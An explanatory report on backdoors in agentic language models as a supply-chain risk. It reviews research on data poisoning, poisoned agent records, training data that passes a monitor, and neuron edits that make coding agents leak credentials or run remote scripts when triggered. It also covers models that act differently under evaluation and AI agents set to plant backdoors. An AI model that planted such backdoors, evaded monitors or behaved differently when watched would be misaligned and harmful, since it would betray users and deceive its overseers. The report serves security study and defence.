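# Backdoors in Agentic Language Models as a Supply-Chain Risk

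## What is a backdoor in a language model, and why is it a supply-chain problem?

A backdoor in a language model is a deliberately planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular condition, the trigger, is met. What the model then does is called the payload. A trigger can be a phrase, a date, a topic or some feature of the environment in which the model runs. The payload can be anything the model is able to output, from a false answer to a command that sends a company's passwords to a stranger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes the attack as implanting a rule that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and behave as usual otherwise. In work the paper reviews, researchers have built backdoors that activate when somebody trains the model further, and others that need several small fragments spread across a conversation.

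Backdoors are a supply-chain problem because most organisations that use language models build their products on a model from another company or from an account on a public website. Anyone who helped make that model could have planted a backdoor in it, and the organisation running it may not know who all of those people were.

### Weights, training and agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. Together, the weights determine how the model responds to any text. Training software sets the weights, so nobody writes them by hand. The software repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

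The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides this work into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, which comes next, the developer trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images or well-written replies. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the software adjusts it towards whatever earned reward, such as code that passed its tests. A developer can adapt the model produced by any of these stages, and the model they start from is called the base model.

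No stage of training produces a readable list of rules. A habit the model learned from honest examples and one that somebody planted are both stored as small differences among billions of numbers, so a backdoor is hard to see. This difficulty makes the cost of training matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nearly everyone starts from weights that another party produced.

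Those are often the weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. They are good enough to build on, but a maker that later discovers a problem in one cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines.

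By itself, a language model only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer runs it in a loop with tools. For example, a user might ask an agent to fix a bug in a program. The harness, which is the software around the model (the *International AI Safety Report* calls it "scaffolding"), passes the request to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is text in an agreed format specifying an action, such as opening a file. The harness opens the file and passes the contents back to the model, which then produces the next call, perhaps to edit a line or run a command. The loop continues until the model indicates that the task is finished. The harness carries out these calls with whatever permissions it has, and the model processes material that the user may never have seen.

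### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model carries out the payload. The false triggering rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it carries out the payload anyway. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write them as

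$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big] \qquad \mathrm{FTR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x) = a^*]\big]$$

Here π is the model, *x* an ordinary input, *x*<sub>δ</sub> the same input with the trigger δ added, and *a*\* the payload. The bold 1 equals one if the statement in its brackets is true and zero if it is false, and 𝔼 averages over inputs. In practice, a tester estimates each rate by counting.

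Suppose we test three models on 100 coding tasks, each prepared once with the trigger and once without. Model A carries out the payload on 80 of the triggered inputs and none of the clean ones, so its attack success rate is 80% and its false triggering rate is 0%. Model B carries it out on 80 triggered inputs and 78 clean ones. B has the same attack success rate as A, but the trigger barely changes its behavior, and ordinary testing would quickly expose it. Model C is benign and never carries out the payload, so its false triggering rate is 0%, the same as A's. We therefore need both rates to identify A as the model with a working, hidden backdoor.

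Zhan and colleagues test their agents this way. They take the openings of 100 software-engineering tasks and insert the trigger, a short comment in the code, to make the first set. The unaltered openings form the second set. The model continues each opening once, and they record whether the continuation contains a command that would send a file of credentials to an outside server. They separately measure how many tasks the model solves, because people would be unlikely to adopt a backdoored model that could no longer do its job.

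A hundred inputs is a small sample. If a backdoor fired on 3% of clean inputs, a tester would see no false triggers among 100 of them about one time in twenty. A low attack success rate can also mislead, because an attacker may get many chances, as Zhan and colleagues point out. A backdoor that fires on 2% of triggered inputs has about a 64% chance of firing at least once in 50 independent attempts.

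Computing an attack success rate requires knowing the trigger, which researchers know because they planted it. A customer who has just downloaded a model doesn't know the trigger. They can still measure how the model behaves on ordinary inputs, but a backdoored model behaves well on those.

### Malicious files, injected instructions and accidents

Three other problems resemble backdoors closely enough that people confuse them, and the remedies differ.

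One kind of backdoor is malicious code in a model file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a language model consists of weights and the code that turns them into answers, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Tampering with the code is ordinary malware. It became a particular problem in machine learning because of pickle, a format for saving Python objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out while it rebuilds the object. *Pickle Scanning*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, says that pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It warns that loading such a file can run arbitrary code, so an attack can happen before the victim asks the model anything.

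Hugging Face designed another format, safetensors, to remove this vulnerability. A safetensors file holds a short header describing how the numbers are laid out, followed by the numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that loading the file cannot run code on the user's machine because it has no executable content. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would let an attacker bypass this protection.

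Safetensors protects against executable code hidden in a model file, but not against a backdoor. A backdoor needs no executable code because it is contained in the model's weights, the numbers that the format stores, so saving a backdoored model as safetensors preserves the backdoor. A malware scanner that passes the file is correct, since the file contains no malware. The harm occurs when the model runs on input containing the trigger and outputs something that a person believes or a harness executes. Microsoft compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and notes that backdoored models are also called "sleeper agents", after an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

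A backdoor differs from a prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Prompt injection can work even if nobody has tampered with the weights, because models do not reliably separate the material they are working on from the instructions they have been given. With a backdoor, the attacker's instruction is already in the weights, and the text only has to supply the trigger, which can look harmless. A filter that searches incoming documents for suspicious instructions may therefore miss a trigger that looks like an ordinary comment in a source file. The two attacks can share a delivery route, since a file that could carry hidden instructions could also carry a trigger. One way to tell them apart is to show the same file to an unrelated model. An injected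 instruction may well work on that model too, whereas a trigger should have no effect on it.

A model can also behave badly under particular conditions without anyone having intended it. Many models perform worse in languages that were scarce in their training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that some of the most advanced models can recognise when they are being evaluated and act differently. From the outside, these conditions and the behaviour they produce look much like a backdoor's trigger and payload. Microsoft also acknowledges that "benign failures" in the making of a model can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. A real backdoor differs in its history, because somebody planted it, and the model's behaviour alone will rarely show whether that happened. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to accuse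 a supplier, though it may not matter much to the user who suffers the consequences.

### From Thompson's compiler to BadNets

The worry is older than language models. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He altered a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code machines run, so that it added a second password known to him whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made the compiler also recognise when it was translating itself and insert both alterations into the new binary. He could then delete both alterations from the source, and the corrupted binary would still turn that clean source into a corrupted compiler.

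Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Even careful reading of the source code offers no protection if the tool that processes it has been tampered with. Users of language models are worse off in one respect, because the weights have no source code to read. The nearest equivalent is the training data and training procedure, which most developers do not publish in full.

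Neural networks acquired their own version of the attack some decades later. *You Are the Trigger* credits Geigel with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network, in 2013. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the field its usual form, and its subtitle already included the phrase "Machine Learning Model Supply Chain". It describes a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier, or who downloads a ready-made one. The customer specifies the network's structure and rejects any model whose accuracy falls short on a private set of test images. An attacker therefore cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, and must fit the detector into the weights of the network the customer specified.

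Gu and colleagues trained networks to recognise American traffic signs, but to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it bore a small sticker. The networks misread between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs, depending on which of three stickers was used. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer testing on clean images would have had little or no way to tell them apart. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

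They also tested what happens when a customer retrains such a network for another task, reading Swedish traffic signs. The new network did well on clean images, with 74.9% accuracy, but fell to 61.6% when the American sticker appeared. A network retrained from a clean one scored 70.2% on the same marked images. When the attacker had strengthened the backdoor before retraining, accuracy on marked images dropped to 45.1%. The result is suggestive rather than conclusive for language models. The customer retrained only the last layers, and the surviving backdoor lowered accuracy on marked images without causing a specific misreading chosen by the attacker.

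### Who can alter a model on its way to an agent

When Gu and colleagues looked at how people obtained models in 2017, their main example was the Caffe Model Zoo, a public list of 39 networks. By August 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) had analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, many of them linked in family trees in which one model is fine-tuned from another. Many people may have handled a model before a company uses it in an agent.

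A language model's supply chain begins with its training data. Anyone who can publish text where a developer collects it can try to influence what the model learns, and so can whoever selects and labels the examples. Increasingly, other models do that work. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the declared ancestry of four unusually well-documented releases and found chains of dependency up to eight steps long. Between 75% and 82% of the links led outside the developer's own organisation. Of the links the paper verified, 28 concerned inherited weights and 350 concerned operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it, mostly by other models. These counts are minimums because they cover only what developers disclosed. For example, the training data for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, includes a mathematical collection selected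 by a filtering program that had learned from ratings by Meta's Llama model. SmolLM3's own documentation does not name Llama. In several cases, the developers had not known of the dependencies. These dependencies are not attacks, and a link in the chain is not by itself a way to plant a backdoor.

The developer of the base model has the most power over it. Its staff choose the data, run the training and hold the weights. A dishonest employee with the right access, an intruder, or the company itself could interfere at any of these points.

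The next group in the supply chain is people who adapt existing models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and publish the result under a new name. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) mapped 109,211 models connected to applications on Hugging Face and report that 42.8% of models rely on other models. An ordinary program usually comes with a file listing the libraries it needs, which a machine can check, but to learn what a model descends from, they had to rely largely on descriptions that the uploaders chose to write. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that those descriptions are getting shorter and that more of them are templates or automatically generated text.

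Many users then want a compressed copy, which stores each weight in fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The developer may supply one, but third parties often make it instead, and whoever makes the copy can change the model first. Compression itself alters the weights, so the copy never matches the original file exactly, and a user can't tell from a mismatch whether someone has tampered with the model.

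An attacker could also tamper with the model through the hub from which the user downloads it, using the uploader's account, the hub's staff or the connection between hub and user. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, can protect against tampering over the connection if someone checks it. Gu and colleagues found a popular model in the Caffe Model Zoo whose published hash did not match the download. It had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. They guessed that the model's author had forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 listings had no hash. They recommended signing models digitally to give users provenance, a verifiable record of where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. But a signature would not reveal a backdoor that the supplier had added before signing.

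At the end of the chain, the company that builds the agent usually trains the model again on its own tasks. Cursor, a coding-tool company, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. It used further pre-training, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as an example of this workflow, not of an attack. In the attack they study, the supplier plants the backdoor before releasing the model. The supplier knows roughly what kind of agent the customer will build, but never sees the customer's data or changes the model again. The trigger only has to be in a file that the agent later opens.

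## How can training plant a hidden behaviour?

Training adjusts a model until its outputs resemble the examples, including any that an attacker wrote. In conditional training, an attacker plants a backdoor by mixing many clean examples, which show the model doing its ordinary job on inputs without the trigger, with a few poisoned ones, which show it carrying out the payload when the trigger is present. The model would get the poisoned examples wrong if it ignored the trigger, and the clean ones wrong if it always carried out the payload. Training reduces both errors, so it moves the weights towards carrying out the payload only when the trigger is present.

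Models routinely learn conditional rules from clean data, such as replying in French to a question in French. A backdoor relies on the same ability, but only the attacker knows the condition.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the result for an agent as

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{*}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

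Here *o* is the agent's observation, such as a web page or the output of a tool, and *t* is the trigger. A policy, π, is a rule that turns observations into actions. The agent follows the malicious policy π<sup>†</sup> if the observation contains the trigger and the ordinary policy π\* if it does not. Both policies have the subscript θ′ because the same set of weights produces them, and they share the model's knowledge of language and tools.

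### Why benchmark scores can stay the same

Many people choose a model by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Unless those tasks happen to contain the trigger, they test only the model's ordinary behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with and without poisoned text. On five standard tests, the poisoned versions of their largest model averaged 58.5% and the clean version averaged 58.3%.

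Planting a backdoor can still damage a model's other abilities. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, found that fine-tuning modern coding models on poisoned examples made them worse at coding in general. A light round of reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Some of the finished models scored higher than the clean baseline, so a customer comparing them by benchmark score would have chosen the backdoored model.

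### An attacker who runs the training

The most powerful attacker is whoever trains the model, whether they are making a base model or adapting one. They can measure the attack success rate and the false triggering rate before release, and retrain the model if they dislike either result. Someone who only slips text into another developer's dataset cannot do this. They do not know how the developer will train the model or what format its agent will use, and they may never find out whether the attack worked.

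In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) for coding agents can lead to remote code execution. An outsider can then run programs of their choice on the victim's machine. A developer can therefore pick up the poison from either training data or a finished model.

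*Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with that warning, measures what a poisoned checkpoint can do. In its experiments, the attacker controls all of the fine-tuning and publishes the weights, but cannot choose who then downloads the model or which harness it runs in. Syros and colleagues tested two open-weight models in three coding harnesses, with payloads that stole data, tampered with the user's system or destroyed files. The trigger arrived in a tool's output, and the payload was a valid tool call, which the harness executed like any other.

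The attack success rate reached 96.2% in the best case. The researchers could make a backdoor work across several harnesses or only in one, and an attacker could use the second kind to target users of a particular product. They concluded that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, because a coding agent has to sustain a long task, reason coherently and still carry out the payload at the right moment. Fine-tuning alone did not achieve a high success rate without damaging coding ability. The researchers expect backdooring to become easier as coding agents and open-weight models improve.

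### Poisoned records for training agents

Other attackers supply only part of what a developer uses. In *Malice in Agentland*, a team led from the software company ServiceNow (Boisvert and colleagues) compares three such attackers. Developers now train many agents on records of tasks, each showing step by step what an agent saw and did. Paying people to produce these records is expensive, so developers often have a strong "teacher" model attempt the tasks and then train a cheaper "student" model on the records.

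An attacker could pose as a data supplier and give the developer some poisoned records. They could also publish a base model that already contains a backdoor, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean records. In the third threat model, the attacker controls only a web page or tool that the teacher model will use. They hide a prompt injection there, the teacher obeys it, and a record of the teacher obeying goes into the student's training data. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning.

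The three attacks were tested on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses tools to complete customer-service tasks for a simulated shop or airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. In both, the payload was a tool call that sent private information, such as the user's details or the goal of the session, to the attacker's server.

| Where the attacker interferes | Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Tasks on which the agent leaked data |
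|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning data | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Base model, then clean fine-tuning | τ-Bench | 50% of the attacker's data | above 90% |
| Base model, then clean fine-tuning | WebArena | 25% of the attacker's data | 100% |
| Environment used by the teacher | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Environment used by the teacher | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

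All of these rates exceed the paper's headline figure of 80%. When the attacker supplied poisoned records, the attack's success depended sharply on their number. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned records had no effect and 80 produced leaks on 1% of tasks, but 100 produced leaks on 97%. On WebArena, 225 records was the smallest number that had any effect. The poisoned agents completed tasks at close to the rate of agents trained only on clean records, so a developer monitoring performance would have had no warning.

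The attack's success also depended on the model's size and the trigger's wording. On τ-Bench, with 5% of the records poisoned, a model with 3 billion weights leaked data on 47% of tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights all leaked on more than 99%. On WebArena, also at 5%, a trigger of natural-looking text worked on 98.2% of tasks, while a string of random identifiers of the same length worked on only 8.4%. Raising the poisoned share to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59%, but the agent's success at its ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. An attacker who wants an unusual trigger may therefore have to accept a visibly worse model.

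Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a developer could remove the backdoor from the base model under favourable conditions. On WebArena, the developer fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data from the same source the attacker had used. The agent got better at its tasks at first but still leaked data every time. There is more evidence on the broader question of whether backdoors generally survive further training.

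Environment poisoning needs the least access, but its results are harder to interpret. The trigger in these tests was the injected instruction to leak data, so a sceptic could call this ordinary prompt injection, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers therefore tried the same text on the student models before training. The models obeyed it on 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks before training, and on 100% and 91.7% afterwards. So the poisoned records made the students much more likely to obey one particular injection. The experiment did not show that a poisoned website can teach a student to respond to a harmless-looking trigger.

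Fine-tuning also raised the student models' task success from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena. The baseline is the same models before any fine-tuning, so much of the gain presumably comes from the useful records around the poisoned ones. To a developer, however, the dataset would appear to have worked.

### Which defences failed

Boisvert and colleagues first tried to detect the poison before training by running the records through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. When a data supplier had planted the poison directly, no guardrail flagged more than 8% of the poisoned records on either benchmark. The one that flagged the most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench records. It was reacting to the addresses and credit card numbers that are common in customer-service records.

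Records from a poisoned environment should be easier to catch because they contain the injected instruction in plain words. One guardrail, AprielGuard, flagged 69.3% of them on WebArena with no false alarms. Two others flagged none on either benchmark, and the researchers suspect that the injected text had manipulated the guardrails too. Even AprielGuard would have left more than 370 poisoned examples in the dataset. The researchers infer that this is enough for an attack, since 225 had some effect in their earlier experiment and 454 worked almost every time. On τ-Bench, the best guardrail caught about a fifth of the poisoned records and would have left 158.

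Guardrails that monitored the agent while it worked were of little use either. For the backdoored base models, the researchers also tested Watch the Weights, which compares the fine-tuned weights with the originals to find the main directions in which they changed. It raises an alarm when the model's internal activity on a task aligns unusually strongly or weakly with those directions. The method caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks, because the data used to set its normal range did not resemble the agent's real work closely enough.

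General-purpose models acting as judges gave the most mixed results. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false alarms, while the larger GPT-5 caught only 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught none and raised false alarms on 89% of harmless cases. Sending data to an outside address is a normal part of some jobs, so a judge has to determine whether the task called for it. These figures come from particular guardrails and models, most of them from 2025, and others may do better. Developers had little reason to trust any of these defences without testing it on their own agent's tasks.

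### How much poison an outsider needs

The attacker with the least access can only publish text and hope that a developer's web crawler collects it. Earlier researchers assumed that such an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed to be at less risk.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They designed these documents to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Larger models usually train on more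 text, and the largest in this study trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers measured this with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

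The same pattern appeared with other payloads. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model so that the trigger made it switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

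Gibberish is a convenient payload for an experiment because researchers can measure it as soon as pre-training ends. It is also easy to produce, since almost any nonsense counts as success and the model does not have to use a tool or write a particular command. The experiment shows that a model can learn to react to a rare trigger from a few hundred documents among hundreds of billions of words, but not that 250 documents could make an agent steal a password. The researchers also did not fine-tune the pre-trained models as a developer would before release. They list both as open questions and say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

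Hu and colleagues took up both questions a year later. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and poisoned up to 0.1% of that text. The attacker could only add documents. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command.

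At the 0.1% rate, the attack on the largest agent succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on a target's computer. The user's own request would supply this trigger, so the attacker would not have to plant anything there. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in other material, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of requests. On inputs without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The backdoor was barely visible straight after pre-training. It emerged when clean fine-tuning taught the model the format in which agents act, so a developer who tested only the pre-trained model could have missed it.

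Such an attack took far more poisoned data than the gibberish attack did. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about half a million poisoned documents. When they cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that had reliably produced gibberish. The comparison is rough, since the models and triggers differed and the 1.4% comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues also did not test the more effective file-path trigger with 2,500 documents. Still, 250 documents is not a sound estimate of how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor an agent.

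An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted under web pages. They worked with copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and did not post anything on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these gives

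$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13% of all the pages an attacker might try. To place 250 poisoned pages in the training data, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000, most of which would have no comments section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. For half a million pages, the same arithmetic gives nearly 400 million attempts. Both figures probably flatter the attacker, because the test comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents in the poisoning experiments were much longer.

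It is also unclear whether larger models make an outsider's job easier. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a milder behaviour, a preference for one company over its rival, and found that larger models retained less of it after fine-tuning. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

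### Data that passes inspection

Developers screen their training data, but an attacker can prepare for that. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this kind of screening at Anthropic. They instructed one of the company's Claude models to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave, and gave it access to a monitor similar to those the company uses. With enough attempts, the Claude model produced data that passed the monitor and still made the small model misaligned.

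The researchers describe the test as deliberately one-sided. Few real attackers could practise against a copy of the developer's own monitor, and monitoring is only one of several defences. The training also produced general misbehaviour, which was not required to wait for a trigger. Still, the experiment shows that training data can be harmful without containing anything a monitor recognises as harmful.

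Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data barely weakens a backdoor, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it made one stronger. In the main experiment, the poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer only in German. Each list answered a request from a user called Michael, and none contained a German word. Earlier research had shown that such lists can pass a trait from one copy of a model to another. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

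They propose an explanation based on a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example involves both a number task and the name Michael, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German, and training tends to attach the trait to the task. The model then answers in English when someone asks for a short story, because the request contains no number task. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the predictor of German, and a name can appear in any request. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for this to work. Unrelated examples alone did not produce the effect.

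The effect was weaker for misalignment, a more worrying trait. With examples of a model cheating on its tests, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7% and left the rate under a normal prompt about the same. All the language models in these experiments were small, with 4 or 8 billion weights, and one did learn German from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it. But an auditor might well test a suspect dataset by training a model on it and looking for bad behaviour. In most of these experiments, that audit would have found little or nothing, and the backdoor would have appeared only after the developer mixed the dataset with clean examples of the same kind.

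## Can a backdoor be added without retraining the model?

Yes. Anyone who can change a finished model's files can add a backdoor by overwriting a small fraction of its weights. They can also add one without changing the weights, by editing one of the text files that accompany them. Some of these methods briefly train the few weights being changed, but none requires the attacker to retrain the whole model or influence the developer's training data.

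### How a small edit creates a condition

A language model produces text one token at a time. To choose each token, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers and passes that list through its layers. Every layer adds something to the list, and the final version determines how likely each possible next token is. Many of the additions come from neurons, the network's simple processing units. In the models discussed here, such a neuron *n* adds

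$$a_n(h)\,w_n$$

where *h* is the list as it reaches the neuron. The activation *a*<sub>n</sub>(*h*) is a single number that measures how strongly the neuron responds to *h*, and *w*<sub>n</sub> is a fixed list of weights. Some of a neuron's weights therefore determine when it responds, and others determine what it adds.

An attacker who controls both when a neuron activates and what it adds to the output can make the model produce a payload only when the text contains a trigger. One neuron activates only on the trigger and makes the payload's first token the most likely next token. A second neuron activates only on the trigger followed by that first token, and makes the second token more likely. Further neurons do the same for each remaining token. On ordinary text, the edited neurons have activations close to zero and add almost nothing to the output.

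Editing so few neurons is enough because, by the last layers, the list of numbers already reflects a great deal about the text, often including whether a particular phrase occurs in it. The edited neurons only have to pick up that information.

### Lazarus

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to attack agents. They call their method Lazarus because it revives dormant neurons, which an attacker can silence with little effect on the model's ordinary predictions. The last feed-forward layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work, has more than 12,000 neurons, and the researchers could silence 128 of them with hardly any change.

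They also proved a limit on how much such an edit has to disturb the model. Let κ be the average change in the model's predictions when the chosen neurons are silent, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose also that a simple linear test can separate the triggered text from ordinary text. Then an edit exists that produces the payload and changes the probability of any next token on ordinary text by an average of at most

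$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. With 128 silent neurons, κ was below 0.001, which gives a bound of about two percentage points. The guarantee covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker included in the calculation.

Edits calculated directly from this theory usually produced the payload, but some disturbed ordinary predictions far more than the bound might suggest. The researchers therefore refined the edits with a few hundred training steps that changed only the selected neurons. So the best results involve some training, but only on a tiny part of the model and with very few examples.

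| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions used | Triggered sessions with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

In these tests, the trigger was an ordinary string that appeared while the agent worked, and the payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. No edited model produced the command in a session without the trigger. The attack also worked on a third model, Gemma-4-31B-it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) gives success rates of 51% to 99.5% for the refined edits on Qwen and Gemma, across both trigger types and different session lengths.

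These rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model predicted the whole payload at the right point. When Nemotron generated text freely, it produced the payload in about 99% of sessions with the trigger and, in one setup, 0.14% of sessions without it, according to The Hacker News. One of the researchers also demonstrated a complete attack, in which a Nemotron model with ten edited neurons worked normally on a broken web server for three turns. After encountering a connection error, it issued a command that downloaded and ran a remote script inside a test container. A single demonstration does not show how often complete attacks succeed, and Zeng and colleagues list measuring this as future work.

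An attacker who does not know which harness the victim uses has a harder job, because each harness accepts tool calls in its own format. One edit of Qwen was meant to work in several harnesses. In the two harnesses used for its examples, it produced the complete action in 74.8% and 26.2% of triggered sessions. In a third, whose format was left out of the examples, it did so in 40.0%.

The edits had little visible effect on normal performance. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original Qwen model solved 61.7% at the first attempt and the two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 problems, all three scored within half a percentage point of each other. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, the score fell from 46.6% (41 of 88 tasks) to 42.0% (37 tasks) for both edited versions. Each model tried each task only once, so chance could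 explain the drop, and a customer who saw the lower score would have no good reason to suspect tampering.

To use Lazarus, an attacker must be able to change the stored weights before someone deploys the model. They don't need access to the victim's harness, system prompt or computer. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could be an insider, someone with a stolen account or access to the system that builds the release, or anyone who publishes a modified copy on a public hub. Microsoft says it has not seen any attacker use the technique.

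Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the attack's central idea in February 2026 while running Claude Opus 4.5. It found that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together. The researchers spent the following months working out the theory, testing the attack and developing defences.

### Backdoors made by AI agents

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) left the whole job of planting backdoors to AI agents. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to backdoor five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content. The other two answer questions about text in images, such as the date on a scanned receipt.

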